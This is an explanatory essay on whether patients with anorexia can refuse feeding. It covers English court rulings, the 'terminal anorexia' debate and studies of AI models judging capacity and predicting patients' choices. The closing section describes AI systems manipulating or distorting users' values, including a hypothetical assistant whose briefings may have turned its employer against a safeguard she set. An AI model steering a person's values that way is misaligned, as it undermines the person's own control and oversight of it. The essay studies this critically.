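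Even when patients recover and are sincerely grateful for treatment, their gratitude may not show that they lacked capacity. Suppose a climber insists on going for the summit in worsening weather, and his friends drag him down. The next day an avalanche sweeps the route, and he thanks them. He may still have been able to weigh the risk when they overruled him. Anna's gratitude could be like his. It would count as evidence of incapacity only if she also described something she had been unable to do, such as imagine a future or think past her fear.

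### Errors in a thousand refusals

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 patients refuse treatment and 200 of them lack capacity. Suppose also that the ordinary test identifies 60 per cent of those who lack capacity and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those who have it. Adding a criterion about values raises the share correctly identified to 80 per cent and the share wrongly flagged to 15 per cent.

| | Ordinary test | With a values criterion |
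|---|---|---|
| Lack capacity and are found (of 200) | 120 | 160 |
| Lack capacity and are missed | 80 | 40 |
| Have capacity and are wrongly flagged (of 800) | 40 | 120 |
| Share of flagged patients who really lack capacity | 75% | 57% |

The new criterion halves the number of patients whose impaired capacity the test misses, but it triples the number who wrongly lose the final say. For each extra patient it protects, two who could have decided for themselves are overruled.

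Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how bad each mistake is. A missed patient may starve to death, and a wrongly flagged patient may live with the memory of being held down and fed. On these numbers, someone who thinks missing a patient is more than twice as bad as wrongly flagging one should prefer the new criterion. But comparing one death with one forced feeding makes the new criterion look better than it is, because some of the missed patients would have accepted treatment a month later, and treatment won't save everyone it is forced on.

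It also depends on how many refusing patients lack capacity. If only 100 of the 1,000 did, the new criterion would identify 20 more of them but wrongly class 90 more people as lacking capacity. If a third did, both numbers would be about 67. The psychiatrists thought roughly a third of the Dutch women had diminished capacity, but that is not a good reason to use a third here, because most of those women were accepting treatment and the figure comes from the kind of judgement whose accuracy is in doubt.

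### Why nobody can check the error rates

Assessors of capacity have no equivalent of the pathology results that show radiologists how often they miss tumours. Van Elburg and colleagues note that capacity can't easily be quantified, and that clinicians' current concept of it derives from American court rulings of the 1980s. As Appelbaum accepts, where to set the threshold is partly society's choice, so examining Anna can't settle it.

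Researchers could ask a panel of experts to spend many hours with each patient and treat its verdict as correct. The panel would probably be better than a hurried doctor at spotting confusion or a hidden false belief. But before judging Anna's case, its members would have to agree on whether a distorted value can take away capacity, and the error rates in the study would depend on that philosophical judgment. If they decided that it can't, every patient whom a values criterion judged to lack capacity on that ground alone would count as an error, and the criterion would look dangerous. If they decided that it can, the ordinary test would miss those same patients and look inadequate.

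When two assessments of the same woman disagree, one of them must be wrong, provided that capacity is either present or absent and hers didn't change in between. The psychiatrists and the MacCAT-T disagreed about 24 of the 68 Dutch women, so on those assumptions at least one of the two methods was wrong about 12 or more of them. The true figure could be much higher, because both methods could also have been wrong about women on whom they agreed.

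Researchers could detect some mistakes without knowing which verdicts are correct. They could give assessors two versions of a case, identical except that the patient accepts a feeding tube in one and refuses it in the other. They could also keep a patient's words the same and change her diagnosis from anorexia to bowel disease. If changing only the choice or the diagnosis changed the verdict, the assessors would be breaking their own rules, regardless of who is right about pathological values.

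## What courts do with a refusal shaped by illness

When a hospital, a patient and a family can't agree, a judge may have to decide, even though nobody can check whether the answer is right. In cases of severe anorexia, English judges usually find that the patient lacks capacity because she can't use or weigh information about food and weight. They then consider her refusal when deciding whether forced treatment is in her best interests, even though they have found that she can't make the decision herself.

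### How much a refusal counts

*A Local Authority v E* (2012) concerned a 32-year-old former medical student with anorexia. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others* (2012), she had eaten no solid food for over a year, and doctors had detained her about ten times in six years. Her parents and care team all thought she should have palliative care and die in comfort. Mr Justice Peter Jackson disagreed, concluding that she lacked capacity and that feeding her against her wishes was in her best interests (Mental Health Law Online, *Re E*, 2012). Butler-Cole, Wenban-Smith and Kohn (2024) note that he would not have overruled her if further treatment had been futile, but he thought it might succeed.

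Other patients' refusals have prevailed. In *The NHS Trust v L*, the court let doctors withhold nutrition if L still resisted after they had taken all reasonable steps to gain her cooperation. 39 Essex Chambers' *The NHS Trust v L & Others* contrasts L with E because L was thought to have almost no prospect of recovery. In *Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust v AB* (2020), Mrs Justice Roberts found that a 28-year-old woman lacked the capacity to decide about tube feeding, but ruled that doctors shouldn't force it on her.

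Judges start from a strong presumption in favour of preserving life. A judge quoted in 39 Essex Chambers' *Re Beatrice (No 2)* said that this presumption may give way to a person's autonomy and dignity. In practice, judges seem to give a refusal more weight when treatment is less likely to work. This is a sensible way to weigh harms, but the outcome then depends heavily on the prognosis, which experts on anorexia often dispute. If Anna lacked capacity, a court would be more likely to respect her refusal after several failed admissions than if she had never had good specialist treatment.

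### Patricia in 2023

Three judges have ruled on the treatment of a woman the courts call Patricia. She has had anorexia since she was about 10, and doctors later diagnosed autism and pathological demand avoidance, a pattern of resisting other people's demands. By 2023 she had been admitted to specialist units 27 times, and staff had tube-fed her under restraint six times, as Mrs Justice Arbuthnot recorded in *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia & Ors* (2025).

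In November 2022 everyone involved in her care agreed that more treatment would probably do harm. One of the NHS trusts treating her asked the court to approve a plan for her to go home and take control of her own life. Professor Paul Robinson, a psychiatrist acting as an independent expert, supported the plan at first. He reported that feeding her under restraint would be extremely unpleasant for everyone and was unlikely to work. But by 9 May 2023 tests suggested that her liver was failing, and three doctors, including Robinson, asked Mr Justice Moor to authorise feeding her under restraint.

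Patricia told the judge that she wanted to live, but that forced feeding had been torture and she would fight it. If anyone tried to impose something on her, she said, "I will down tools". She had promised to eat more, and had gone from 700 to 1,200 calories a day in less than a week.

Robinson described Patricia's anorexia as a partner that controlled part of her mind and stopped her carrying out her wishes. He would not let a patient of his die from it. Under cross-examination he effectively accepted that, on his view, it would never be right to stop treating her. His description might explain why she refused food, but it doesn't show that feeding her by force would help. If the illness made her lose weight every time she left hospital, it could do so again after the tube came out. Another doctor expected her resistance to fade once nutrition reached her brain. Patricia had agreed to tube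 feeding in 2022, to avoid detention, and said after a few days that it was no big deal.

In *Z NHS Foundation Trust & Anor v Patricia & Ors* (2023), Mr Justice Moor said he had changed his mind more than once while listening to the evidence. He found reason to believe that Patricia couldn't decide about her treatment, although she could instruct her own lawyers. He still refused to authorise force, because she had kept her promise, compulsion had never worked in the long term, and nobody had properly assessed the risks of restraining her. He took her wish to live seriously, but thought her only long-term chance was to increase her intake herself. He asked her to consider agreeing to a feeding tube if her liver got worse.

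On 15 May he declared that feeding her under restraint was not in her best interests during that admission. Robinson had told him that when asked to do something that might make her gain weight, she did the opposite, because the illness had taken over her decision-making.

By October she was eating less again. She now wanted to enter a specialist unit, but none would accept her because she was too ill. In *Patricia (No 4), Re* (2023), Moor extended his declaration to cover all hospital admissions and any medical treatment against her wishes. He said this gave her "the autonomy that she has craved", and accepted that she would probably die.

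The October order was harder to justify than the May one. In May, Moor could point out that the patient was doing what she had said she would do, but by October she no longer was. He still had good evidence that force had failed, and nobody in court objected to the order. Evidence that force doesn't work is a reason not to use it, but it doesn't show that a patient who lacks capacity can manage the decision herself.

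### The order that Arbuthnot lifted

By March 2025 Patricia weighed about 19 kilograms and had a body mass index of about 7. Her parents and aunt, who hadn't been parties to the 2023 case, believed that the hospital was about to discharge her to a palliative setting. They asked the court to lift Moor's order.

The hospital had tried to help her with her consent. In January 2025 a specialist unit closed three of its beds so that its staff could support her for 14 hours a day. Patricia helped plan the meals and chose foods she would accept. She was meant to eat 1,200 calories a day for 10 to 12 weeks, but she couldn't keep to the plan and the unit ended the programme after eight days.

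Patricia opposed her family's application. She repeatedly told the court by email that she could work with a unit only if the order remained in place, because otherwise she would live in fear of force. But she had also texted her aunt that she didn't want to die and that she wanted to walk up mountains and swim in the sea.

The family's psychiatrist, Dr Ibrahim, said that Patricia's priorities came from a fear of gaining weight and not from the values she had held before the illness, and that values driven by illness didn't come from a patient's authentic self. Arbuthnot pointed out that Patricia had been ill since she was about ten, so it would be hard to separate her authentic values from those driven by the illness. She had never had values or beliefs that were not "enmeshed" with her anorexia. The judge therefore could not look to a healthy adult life for the values Patricia would have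 with capacity.

Arbuthnot relied more on what Patricia wanted now, which was to live, walk and travel. She couldn't do these things without eating more. According to her consultant, she thought she was in little danger because she had survived for a long time at a very low weight. Arbuthnot concluded that she didn't accept the link between eating and living. The ordinary test covers this failure of appreciation. Anna doesn't make this mistake, so a judge would need a different reason to find that she lacked capacity.

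The judge also accepted that anorexia was part of who Patricia was, but she agreed with the family's barrister that the 2023 order had let the anorexia "call the shots". These two ideas are hard to combine. If the illness is a separate force controlling Patricia, overruling it might free her to do what she wants. If it is part of her, overruling it also overrules her, and a judge needs another reason to do so. Her wish to live is such a reason in either case.

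On 31 July 2025 Arbuthnot lifted the order. She thought Moor's decisions had been right when he made them but had since put "an impossible burden" on Patricia, because they required her to agree to treatment that her anorexia prevented her from accepting. This resembles the view that some patients want to eat but can't. Patricia faced no threat of force in January, but she still couldn't follow a plan she had helped write.

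Moor had foreseen that she might get worse, but apparently not that his order would help to keep her out of treatment. When her local services approached specialist units in November 2023, none would consider her, and they gave his ruling as one reason. Lifting the order removed that obstacle. It is less clear that this also removed the burden of treatment, since Patricia said the order made treatment bearable.

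Arbuthnot called the balance of harm and benefit "nearly equal". Patricia's consultant thought force-feeding was not in her best interests, and two specialists in restraint had refused to attempt it because of the danger to her. The experts disagreed widely about her chances of recovery. In 2023 Robinson had put them at 5 per cent or less, although he later explained that he meant complete recovery. Ibrahim cited research in which 70 per cent of patients had a good outcome, but he had met Patricia only three times and hadn't read her records before he first gave evidence. The near certainty that she would die if nothing changed was decisive. Arbuthnot stressed that she wasn't ordering anyone to force-feed Patricia, and left the choice of treatment to the clinicians.

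Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does a Court of Protection order do more harm than good?* criticises the 2023 order's emphasis on autonomy, a word that doesn't appear in the Mental Capacity Act. It suggests that a judge who hands the decision back to a patient whose wishes are deeply ambivalent may be abdicating responsibility. It also says that supporters of the disability-rights approach have no clear answer for such patients either.

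### What detention changed in 2026

In September 2025 Patricia entered a specialist unit run by Cygnet Healthcare, which detained her under the Mental Health Act. At first she mostly had supplement drinks, and staff fed her by tube when she didn't take enough. They had to do this more and more often. In March 2026 a tribunal refused to discharge her. On 1 July the clinician in charge stopped all food by mouth. Staff began to feed her entirely by tube, twice a day, using restraint and sedation, which hadn't happened before in 17 years of treatment.

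Patricia was still willing to eat and drink. She said she didn't oppose treatment in principle but objected to a false choice between forced feeding and no feeding. Cygnet replied that nothing less than forced feeding would work and that her life would be in danger if it had to stop. Patricia asked the Court of Protection to rule that she had capacity to decide, that forced feeding was against her best interests, and that Cygnet had breached her rights by refusing to get an independent second opinion.

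On 23 July 2026 Mr Justice Peel (2026) dismissed Patricia's application. He found, on an interim view, reason to believe she lacked capacity, but held that the court had no power to make the orders she wanted. Section 28 of the Mental Capacity Act prevents anyone from using that Act to give or consent to psychiatric treatment that detention law regulates. Patricia's barrister argued that the section doesn't mention stopping treatment, which was what she was asking the court to do. Peel answered that treatment and non-treatment are "two sides of the same coin", and that if the court stopped the tube feeding, it would in effect be rewriting the clinicians' plan.

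Neither side's barrister had found an earlier judgment that fully considered this point. Peel therefore didn't have to decide what Patricia's wish to live implied or whether her refusal came from the illness, which were questions for the clinician. In 2025 Arbuthnot had left the treatment to clinicians so that a unit would have the flexibility to accept her. A year later, that flexibility included a regime that no Court of Protection judge had examined on its merits.

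Under detention law, a hospital can continue giving a detained patient medication after three months only with her consent or a second doctor's approval. It doesn't need either to feed her by tube. This is hard to defend, because being held down and fed twice a day is at least as intrusive as taking a tablet. The same rules would apply to Anna if her psychiatrist detained her.

### FF and the decision to stop using force

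Five weeks before Arbuthnot lifted Patricia's order, Mr Justice McKendrick ended forced feeding for a woman known as FF in *Leeds and York Partnership NHS Foundation Trust v FF & Anor* (2025). FF was in her thirties, had a university degree and had been diagnosed with anorexia at 18. The judge described feeds during which up to eight staff in spit shields and arm guards restrained her. FF called food poison and compared forced feeding to rape. Staff hadn't needed to force-feed her since February 2024, but she knew they would if she refused to drink for 48 hours. After almost 17 months of this, her body mass index had risen only from 12.8 to 13.6.

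The nurse in charge of her treatment, who had known her for 15 years, said that FF didn't want to die but wanted the torture and fear to end. McKendrick found FF's wishes hard to establish, but concluded that she wanted both to stay alive and to stop the "poison". The hospital trust, her father and the Official Solicitor, who represents people unable to conduct their own cases, agreed that she lacked capacity and that force should end. A psychiatrist giving the trust a second opinion also agreed. McKendrick ruled that force was keeping her alive but was extremely burdensome and futile as a treatment for anorexia. FF's team would continue to offer food, drink and care.

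There were reasons to hope this might work. Novak and Murphy (2025), who observed the hearing, report in *No more force (or threat of force) to compel feeding of woman* that the nurse thought detention was helping to keep FF ill. FF feared that people would stop caring for her if she seemed better. She had also cooperated with treatment and gained weight when she once developed a serious lung infection.

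The rulings on FF and Patricia differ, but in each case the judge ended the approach that had failed most recently. FF's doctors had relied on force, which wasn't working. Patricia had nearly died while her doctors relied on consent.

Two pieces of evidence raise doubts about the FF ruling. During an admission that ended in 2015, doctors had restored FF's weight to the normal range, and the second-opinion psychiatrist asked why they couldn't do so again, although he still supported ending the use of force. Two days before the judgment, FF wrote in her diary that she needed to stay on her section and didn't want control. McKendrick quoted the entry but didn't say how much weight he gave it. If FF can eat only when someone threatens to make her, ending the threat may put the same burden on her that Arbuthnot thought Moor had put on Patricia.

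### Who decides and who can reopen a decision

Who can review a feeding decision depends on whether the patient is detained and on what her clinicians want to do.

| The patient's position | Who decides | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|
| She lacks capacity and isn't detained | Usually the professional proposing the treatment | The Court of Protection, applying her best interests |
| She is detained, and her clinician wants to treat the disorder | The clinician, whether or not she has capacity | The High Court, by judicial review or a human rights claim; a tribunal can end her detention |
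| She is detained, and her clinician doesn't want to impose life-saving treatment | The clinician | The High Court, if someone asks it to |

Patricia could therefore still challenge her feeding in the High Court. Earlier cases that McKendrick reviewed allow a judge to examine the merits of compulsory treatment and sometimes to hear witnesses. But the judge asks whether the treatment has been convincingly shown to be medically necessary, and gives particular weight to the views of those treating the patient. By contrast, the Court of Protection tries to start from the patient's point of view.

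A court may never review a decision to stop treatment. One judge has said that a trust would be "well advised" to go to court if withholding treatment could kill a detained patient, but Peel noted that there is no obligation to do so if everyone agrees. E's case suggests why review can matter even then. Her parents and doctors were unanimous, and the judge who disagreed with them considered her position only because her local authority was concerned enough to apply.

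Anyone who wants to reopen a Court of Protection decision has to give the judge a good reason not to follow it. The reasons Arbuthnot listed were a change of circumstances, persuasive new evidence, and a situation that the earlier judgment doesn't clearly cover, and she relied on the last. Doughty Street Chambers' *Court of Protection removes barriers for anorexic woman to receive life-saving treatment* (2025) describes her ruling as the first in an eating disorder case to reverse an order that had prevented access to life-saving treatment.

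The court doesn't supervise its orders after making them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy argues that the people who obtained an order must keep checking whether it still serves the patient. It praises the order in FF's case for allowing clinicians to respond if her circumstances changed, whereas people treated Moor's order as permanent. About 17 months passed between his October ruling and the family's application. A fixed review date would have taken little effort to set, and with one a judge might have learned of the refusals by specialist units much sooner.

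Even a judge who reopens a case can choose only from treatments that someone will provide. Patricia's family had wanted her fed until she reached a normal weight for the first time, but by May 2025 no unit was willing to attempt this, so Arbuthnot couldn't choose it.

### The dispute over "terminal anorexia"

Some doctors think that a small group of patients should be able to stop treatment and receive palliative care, as people dying of other illnesses do. In *Terminal anorexia nervosa* (2022), Jennifer Gaudiani, Alyssa Bogetz and Joel Yager described three patients who had died and proposed four criteria for recognising others like them:

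- a diagnosis of anorexia nervosa
- an age of 30 or over
- persistent engagement in the past with high-quality care from a range of eating disorder professionals
- a clear and consistent statement, from a patient with capacity, that she understands further treatment to be futile, chooses to stop trying to prolong her life and accepts that she will die

They also argued that these patients should have access to assisted dying where it is legal. The proposal drew strong objections. Angela Guarda and colleagues replied in *Terminal anorexia nervosa is a dangerous term* (2022) that nobody could or should define the category. Some people recover after many years of illness, and doctors cannot reliably predict who will. The label might also put patients off treatment, as such forecasts sometimes did for Elwyn, and so make the prediction come true.

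The third criterion also depends on what care a patient could get. FF's father told the court that she asked her family doctor for help in 2021, when she felt the illness returning, and was told her body mass index was too high for a referral. He thought her steep decline began then. A patient could give up partly because services had turned her away when treatment was more likely to work.

Yager, Gaudiani and a colleague replied to their critics in *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance*. They pointed out that some patients die despite compulsory treatment, and called for specialists in both fields to agree on a definition and produce guidance. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks doctors should never stop treatment, but it doesn't answer the objection about prediction, because specialists could agree on a definition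 and still be wrong about which patients will die.

Patricia's case gives some reason for caution about such predictions. In October 2023 Moor feared her death was imminent, and in 2025 the witnesses agreed that she would probably die very soon if nothing changed. She was still alive in July 2026. She had received intensive care throughout, and later forced feeding, so her survival doesn't show that she will recover or that the doctors were wrong to be alarmed. But a confident forecast in 2023 could easily have become a reason to stop looking for a unit that would take her.

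The proposal would not have applied to her anyway, because she was under 30, wanted to live and, in the judges' view, probably lacked capacity. FF was old enough, but she didn't want to die either, and everyone agreed that she lacked capacity. Most patients in these court cases want to live but can't bring themselves to eat enough, so they don't fit criteria that describe a patient who accepts death and can decide about it. In England, a patient who has capacity and isn't detained can already refuse a feeding tube without being labelled terminal.

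Anna is too young to meet the criteria and doesn't accept that she should die. If she were still ill at 30 and had come to accept it, the decision would depend on the fourth criterion. A doctor who thought she had capacity could offer her palliative care, while one who thought her choice came from the illness could detain her and order tube feeding.

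## What AI systems have been tested on

An AI might help Anna's doctors by applying a capacity test to what she says, predicting what she would choose if she had capacity, or judging whether her dread of gaining weight is really her own. Researchers have some evidence on the first two, nearly all of it from written cases and hypothetical decisions. They seem to have none on judging whether a value is a person's own, which Anna's doctors find hardest.

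### Applying a capacity test

Very few researchers have asked a language model (an AI that produces text, such as ChatGPT) to judge capacity. No one seems to have published a study in which a model scored a MacCAT-T interview or assessed a patient refusing treatment for anorexia.

The closest research on interviews tests whether models can rate symptoms. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026), ten models read transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated each patient on 100 items, and their ratings were compared with an expert panel's. The two best models rated 72 per cent of the items correctly, which put them at the 64th percentile of 108 early-career clinicians who had watched the full recordings. The clinicians tended to find symptoms that weren't there, while the models more often answered that an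 item couldn't be assessed. These results are encouraging for using models to score structured interviews, but rating a symptom such as low mood correctly doesn't show whether the patient has the capacity to decide about a treatment such as a feeding tube.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) tested three models on a task closer to assessing capacity, using the files of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had sent to one hospital. A board of three specialists had examined each person and recommended a form of guardianship, a legal adviser or no measure. The researchers turned each file into a short written case, left out the board's conclusion, and gave the case to each model along with the relevant law. The table shows how many times each model chose the same option as the board.

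| Board's recommendation | Cases | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship because of mental disorder | 154 | 150 | 147 | 143 |
| Guardianship at the person's own request | 27 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| A legal adviser | 18 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| No guardianship | 34 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
| All cases, including one of another kind | 234 | 193 (82.5%) | 202 (86.3%) | 186 (79.5%) |

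A crude rule based only on diagnosis would have matched the board in 78 to 80 per cent of cases, according to the study's counts. The rule recommends nothing for people without a diagnosis, an adviser for people with a mild intellectual disability, and full guardianship for everyone else. It has the benefit of hindsight, but it does about as well as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and not much worse than the other two models. The overall scores therefore can't show that the models considered what each person was able to do. The models could have matched most of the board's decisions by inferring incapacity from a diagnosis, which English capacity law forbids.

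In about two-thirds of the errors, the models confused full guardianship with guardianship at the person's own request, partly because the written cases didn't include whether anyone had made a request. Still, the models mostly erred towards full guardianship, which would have taken away more rights than the board thought necessary.

A month later, each model gave the same answer in at least 94 per cent of cases, so a second run would have repeated most of the mistakes. The explanations did not reveal the mistakes either. Specialists rated as adequate 84 per cent of the explanations they scored. By the board's standard, the models wrongly chose full guardianship dozens of times, but safety checks flagged only four of the 702 answers for poor justification or for ignoring a less restrictive option.

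The models were also given findings that doctors had already made. In the study's sample case, a psychiatrist had found "impaired insight and judgment" in a woman with Alzheimer's disease. In Anna's case, doctors disagree about whether there is any impairment.

### When the facts stay the same

Support boards in Poland make a related judgement when they decide whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term care because her ability to live independently is very limited. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave 18 physicians and 17 psychologists ten invented cases each, about people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged two versions of every case three times. The professionals and the models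 all rated the person's functioning from 1 to 5 and then decided whether she needed the care.

Physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly, but on average the physicians said yes to care in 3.67 of their ten cases and the psychologists in 5.35. The models said yes in 3.57, close to the physicians' average.

The ratings of functioning were not significantly related to the decisions about care for either the experts or the models. Wodziński and colleagues call this inconsistent, since one would expect people who function worse to get care more often. But they appear to have compared each rater's total number of yes answers with that rater's general level of scoring. If so, they found that harsh scorers didn't grant care more often. An individual physician could still have reserved care for the people she scored lowest. The samples were also so small that the study could have missed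 a real relationship.

Under Polish rules, a person's independence depends on whether she can meet her "basic life needs" without help. When the researchers asked what this phrase meant, most of the psychologists included emotional and social needs, while most of the physicians meant things like eating, dressing and walking. Most of the models gave definitions like the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed communication as a need, but it didn't answer yes more often as a result.

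Something similar could happen with the English phrase "use or weigh". Two psychiatrists could agree on every fact about Anna and reach different verdicts because only one thinks that weighing includes being moved by the risk of death. If many hospitals used the same model, the same interpretation of the phrase would apply to all their patients, and nobody might notice that the results depended on it.

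The models also filled in a questionnaire about intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. They averaged 41 points out of 45, against 29 for the experts, but higher scores weren't associated with more consistent decisions. If a model assessing Anna added that it could be mistaken, her doctors would learn little about how carefully it had judged her.

Wodziński and colleagues also changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the information or the expression on a person's face in a photograph. Neither change significantly affected the experts or the models, though the changes may have been too subtle. The same method could show whether a model rates a patient's capacity lower when she refuses a feeding tube than when she accepts it, but nobody seems to have tried this.

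The treatment advice AI models give seems to depend on who asks. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 mental health cases, including one of anorexia, in three versions, with a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, or a patient describing herself. They asked 41 models what treatment they would recommend and collected 35,055 answers. The models advised seeing a professional in 95 per cent of answers to caregivers and patients, and in 66 per cent of answers to clinicians.

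The stimulant lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. In response to open questions, the models suggested it in 92 per cent of answers to clinicians, 36 per cent to caregivers and 18 per cent to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79 per cent, so the models could identify the drug but were much less likely to suggest it to patients who didn't ask about medication. The figures for the three groups aren't directly comparable, however, because the clinicians' versions of the questions always named the diagnosis and most of the others only described symptoms.

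Flathers and colleagues had no set of correct answers, because experts disagree about many of these treatments, and they didn't ask whether the person could make her own decisions. The models rated lisdexamfetamine as a poor choice for anorexia, where it carries serious risks. But if Anna wrote only that she sometimes lost control of her eating, a model would have to recognise anorexia from that alone, which the audit didn't test.

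### Predicting what a patient would choose

When a patient can't decide, doctors often ask her relatives what she would have wanted. Researchers have tested how accurately relatives answer by asking patients what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and asking the relatives to guess those choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. A later summary in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71 per cent between the guesses and the patients' choices.

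In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to improve on this. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about characteristics such as age, religion, education and attitudes, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a particular patient would probably choose, based on the answers of people like her.

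Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, therefore proposed further training a language model on material by or about the individual patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of the idea, gives social media posts as an example of such material.

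Two years later, the personalised predictor is still mostly a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they haven't yet finished and tested a prototype. They report that two of their critics, Starke and Jox, have since built a similar predictor with colleagues, using somewhat different methods. It was 70.6 per cent accurate, about the same as relatives. Earp and colleagues also cite a model that used interviews to predict people's attitudes and preferences outside medicine. They say it was about 85 per cent accurate, which is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

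It is hard to know whether such figures would hold in a hospital. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* says that algorithms that predict shopping can be more than 95 per cent accurate. A shop soon finds out whether a customer bought something, but doctors can't ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction was right, and she may die before they can. Earp and colleagues point out that even if she recovers, she may not give the answer she would have given before. Researchers therefore test predictors mostly on people who can still decide, using imagined situations.

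*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test with 15 people in Singapore, all over 40. Participants told an AI agent which activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. For each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw what the agent recommended for them. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model, with each participant's latest answers added to its instructions.

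Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite and then accepted the agent's recommendation. The agent matched their original choices in only 56 cases (75 per cent). According to the study's table, guessing the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53, so the agent's information about each person improved its predictions very little.

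The nine changes of mind may have been improvements if the agent raised something the participant had overlooked. But when people change their minds to match a prediction, the prediction looks more accurate than it was. A frightened or starving patient might also be easier to persuade than a healthy volunteer. One participant noticed the opposite problem, that the agent "just followed what I want".

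### A predictor trained on what Anna wrote

Suppose Anna's doctors trained a personalised predictor on everything she has written since she was 14, including her messages, diaries and posts about food. It would learn that she counts calories, avoids dinners with friends and dreads being weighed. It would predict that she would refuse the feeding tube, and it would probably be right, but Anna can tell her doctors that herself. They want to know whether to act on the value behind her refusal, and the predictor would have learned that value from the same ten years of illness that make them doubt it.

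A more accurate predictor wouldn't help, because it would reproduce Anna's dread of gaining weight more faithfully. If researchers checked its predictions against her present answers, a version that left out the influence of the illness would score worse.

Earp and colleagues want to predict a patient's choice from the values she held when she was last autonomous. That makes sense for a man who had a stroke last week, but for Anna, someone would first have to decide when she was last autonomous. If she has capacity now, her doctors can ask her. If she lost it to the illness years ago, they may have to rely on what she wrote at 13, when she had probably never thought about risking her life for anything. For the woman who fell ill at seven, there would be almost nothing from before the illness to train a model on.

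The doctors could try to remove whatever Anna wrote under the influence of the illness. A list of calories would be easy to identify. But a message telling a friend that discipline mattered more to her than being liked could reflect the anorexia or a trait she had before it. Whoever sorted her messages would have to settle that disputed question, and the predictor would then reproduce that person's judgment.

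Researchers could also train an AI on people who have recovered, and ask it what Anna would say if she recovered too. They could check its predictions against patients who later got better. This might help with Hawkins's test, which is based on the patient's later view of the choice. But a correct prediction wouldn't show that Anna's present view isn't her own, because treatment might have changed what she values. The training data would also leave out everyone who never recovered.

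Researchers can't test whether an AI can tell if a value is the patient's own, because they have no agreed answers to check it against. They could test whether it notices when a patient's current preferences conflict with her underlying values. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making*, which discusses using language models in capacity assessments, describes checking for such conflicts as a valuable part of an assessment. A model might find that Anna has written every spring for five years about going to university, which is hard to reconcile with risking death now. Her psychiatrist could ask her about that, but he would still have to decide which of the two wishes to act on.

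## Which clinical practices an AI could adopt

Anna's psychiatrist has a specific reason to question her values, because anorexia often changes what people value. An AI could work for someone whose values have changed without any illness. Wei Dai, who writes about the risks of AI, calls this a human safety problem. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he lists the power AI gives people and manipulation by AI, intended or not, as possible causes.

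Dai compares people with machine-learning systems, which often fail in situations unlike those in their training data. People formed their values in a fairly narrow range of situations, and someone who suddenly gains enormous power may have no sensible values about how to use it. An AI could also distort a user's values while trying to help her. If it searches for whatever she likes most, it may find something addictive, or an argument that is persuasive but wrong. Other people could deliberately use their own AIs to change what she wants. Dai thinks these people would have the advantage, because they can easily check whether she has adopted the new value, while an AI defending her has to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

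One objection to the comparison is that people, unlike an image classifier, can notice that a situation is strange and think carefully about it. Dai answers that careful reasoning can also lead people badly astray, and that cults and conspiracy theories already exploit this. Another objection is that an AI serving someone has only her values to go by, so it is hard to see what it could mean for them to be wrong. Defenders of value neutrality would raise much the same objection with Anna's doctors.

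Dai has suggested that an AI might aim at what idealised versions of people would want, who would live in safe, familiar surroundings and face new experiences only when they were ready. This resembles the English requirement to consider the values a patient would have if she had capacity. Dai's proposal is no easier to apply, because someone has to predict what a person who doesn't exist would conclude. One critic would often trust real people more, since they know what their own circumstances are like.

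### A company head who changes her mind

Suppose a manager called Ruth has argued for staff consultation for 15 years. She gives her AI assistant a rule: before it carries out any plan that would make someone lose their job, it must send the plan to the staff representatives, wait two weeks and show her their reply. Ruth then gains control of the company. A year later she tells the AI to drop the rule. She says consultation is slow, the staff object to everything, and she now knows what the company needs. She is healthy, and she can describe exactly what the staff would lose.

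She may have learned from experience that the rule doesn't work. Power may have made her care less about what other people think. Or the AI may have changed her mind, because it has written her briefings all year and presented each objection as an obstacle. Her instruction would be the same in all three cases.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines whether an AI should satisfy a person's past, present or future preferences when they differ. To use invented numbers for Ruth's case, keeping the rule is worth 8 and dropping it 3 by the values she held when she wrote it. By her present values, keeping it is worth 4 and dropping it 9. An AI would therefore keep the rule if it served her past preferences and drop it if it served her present ones.

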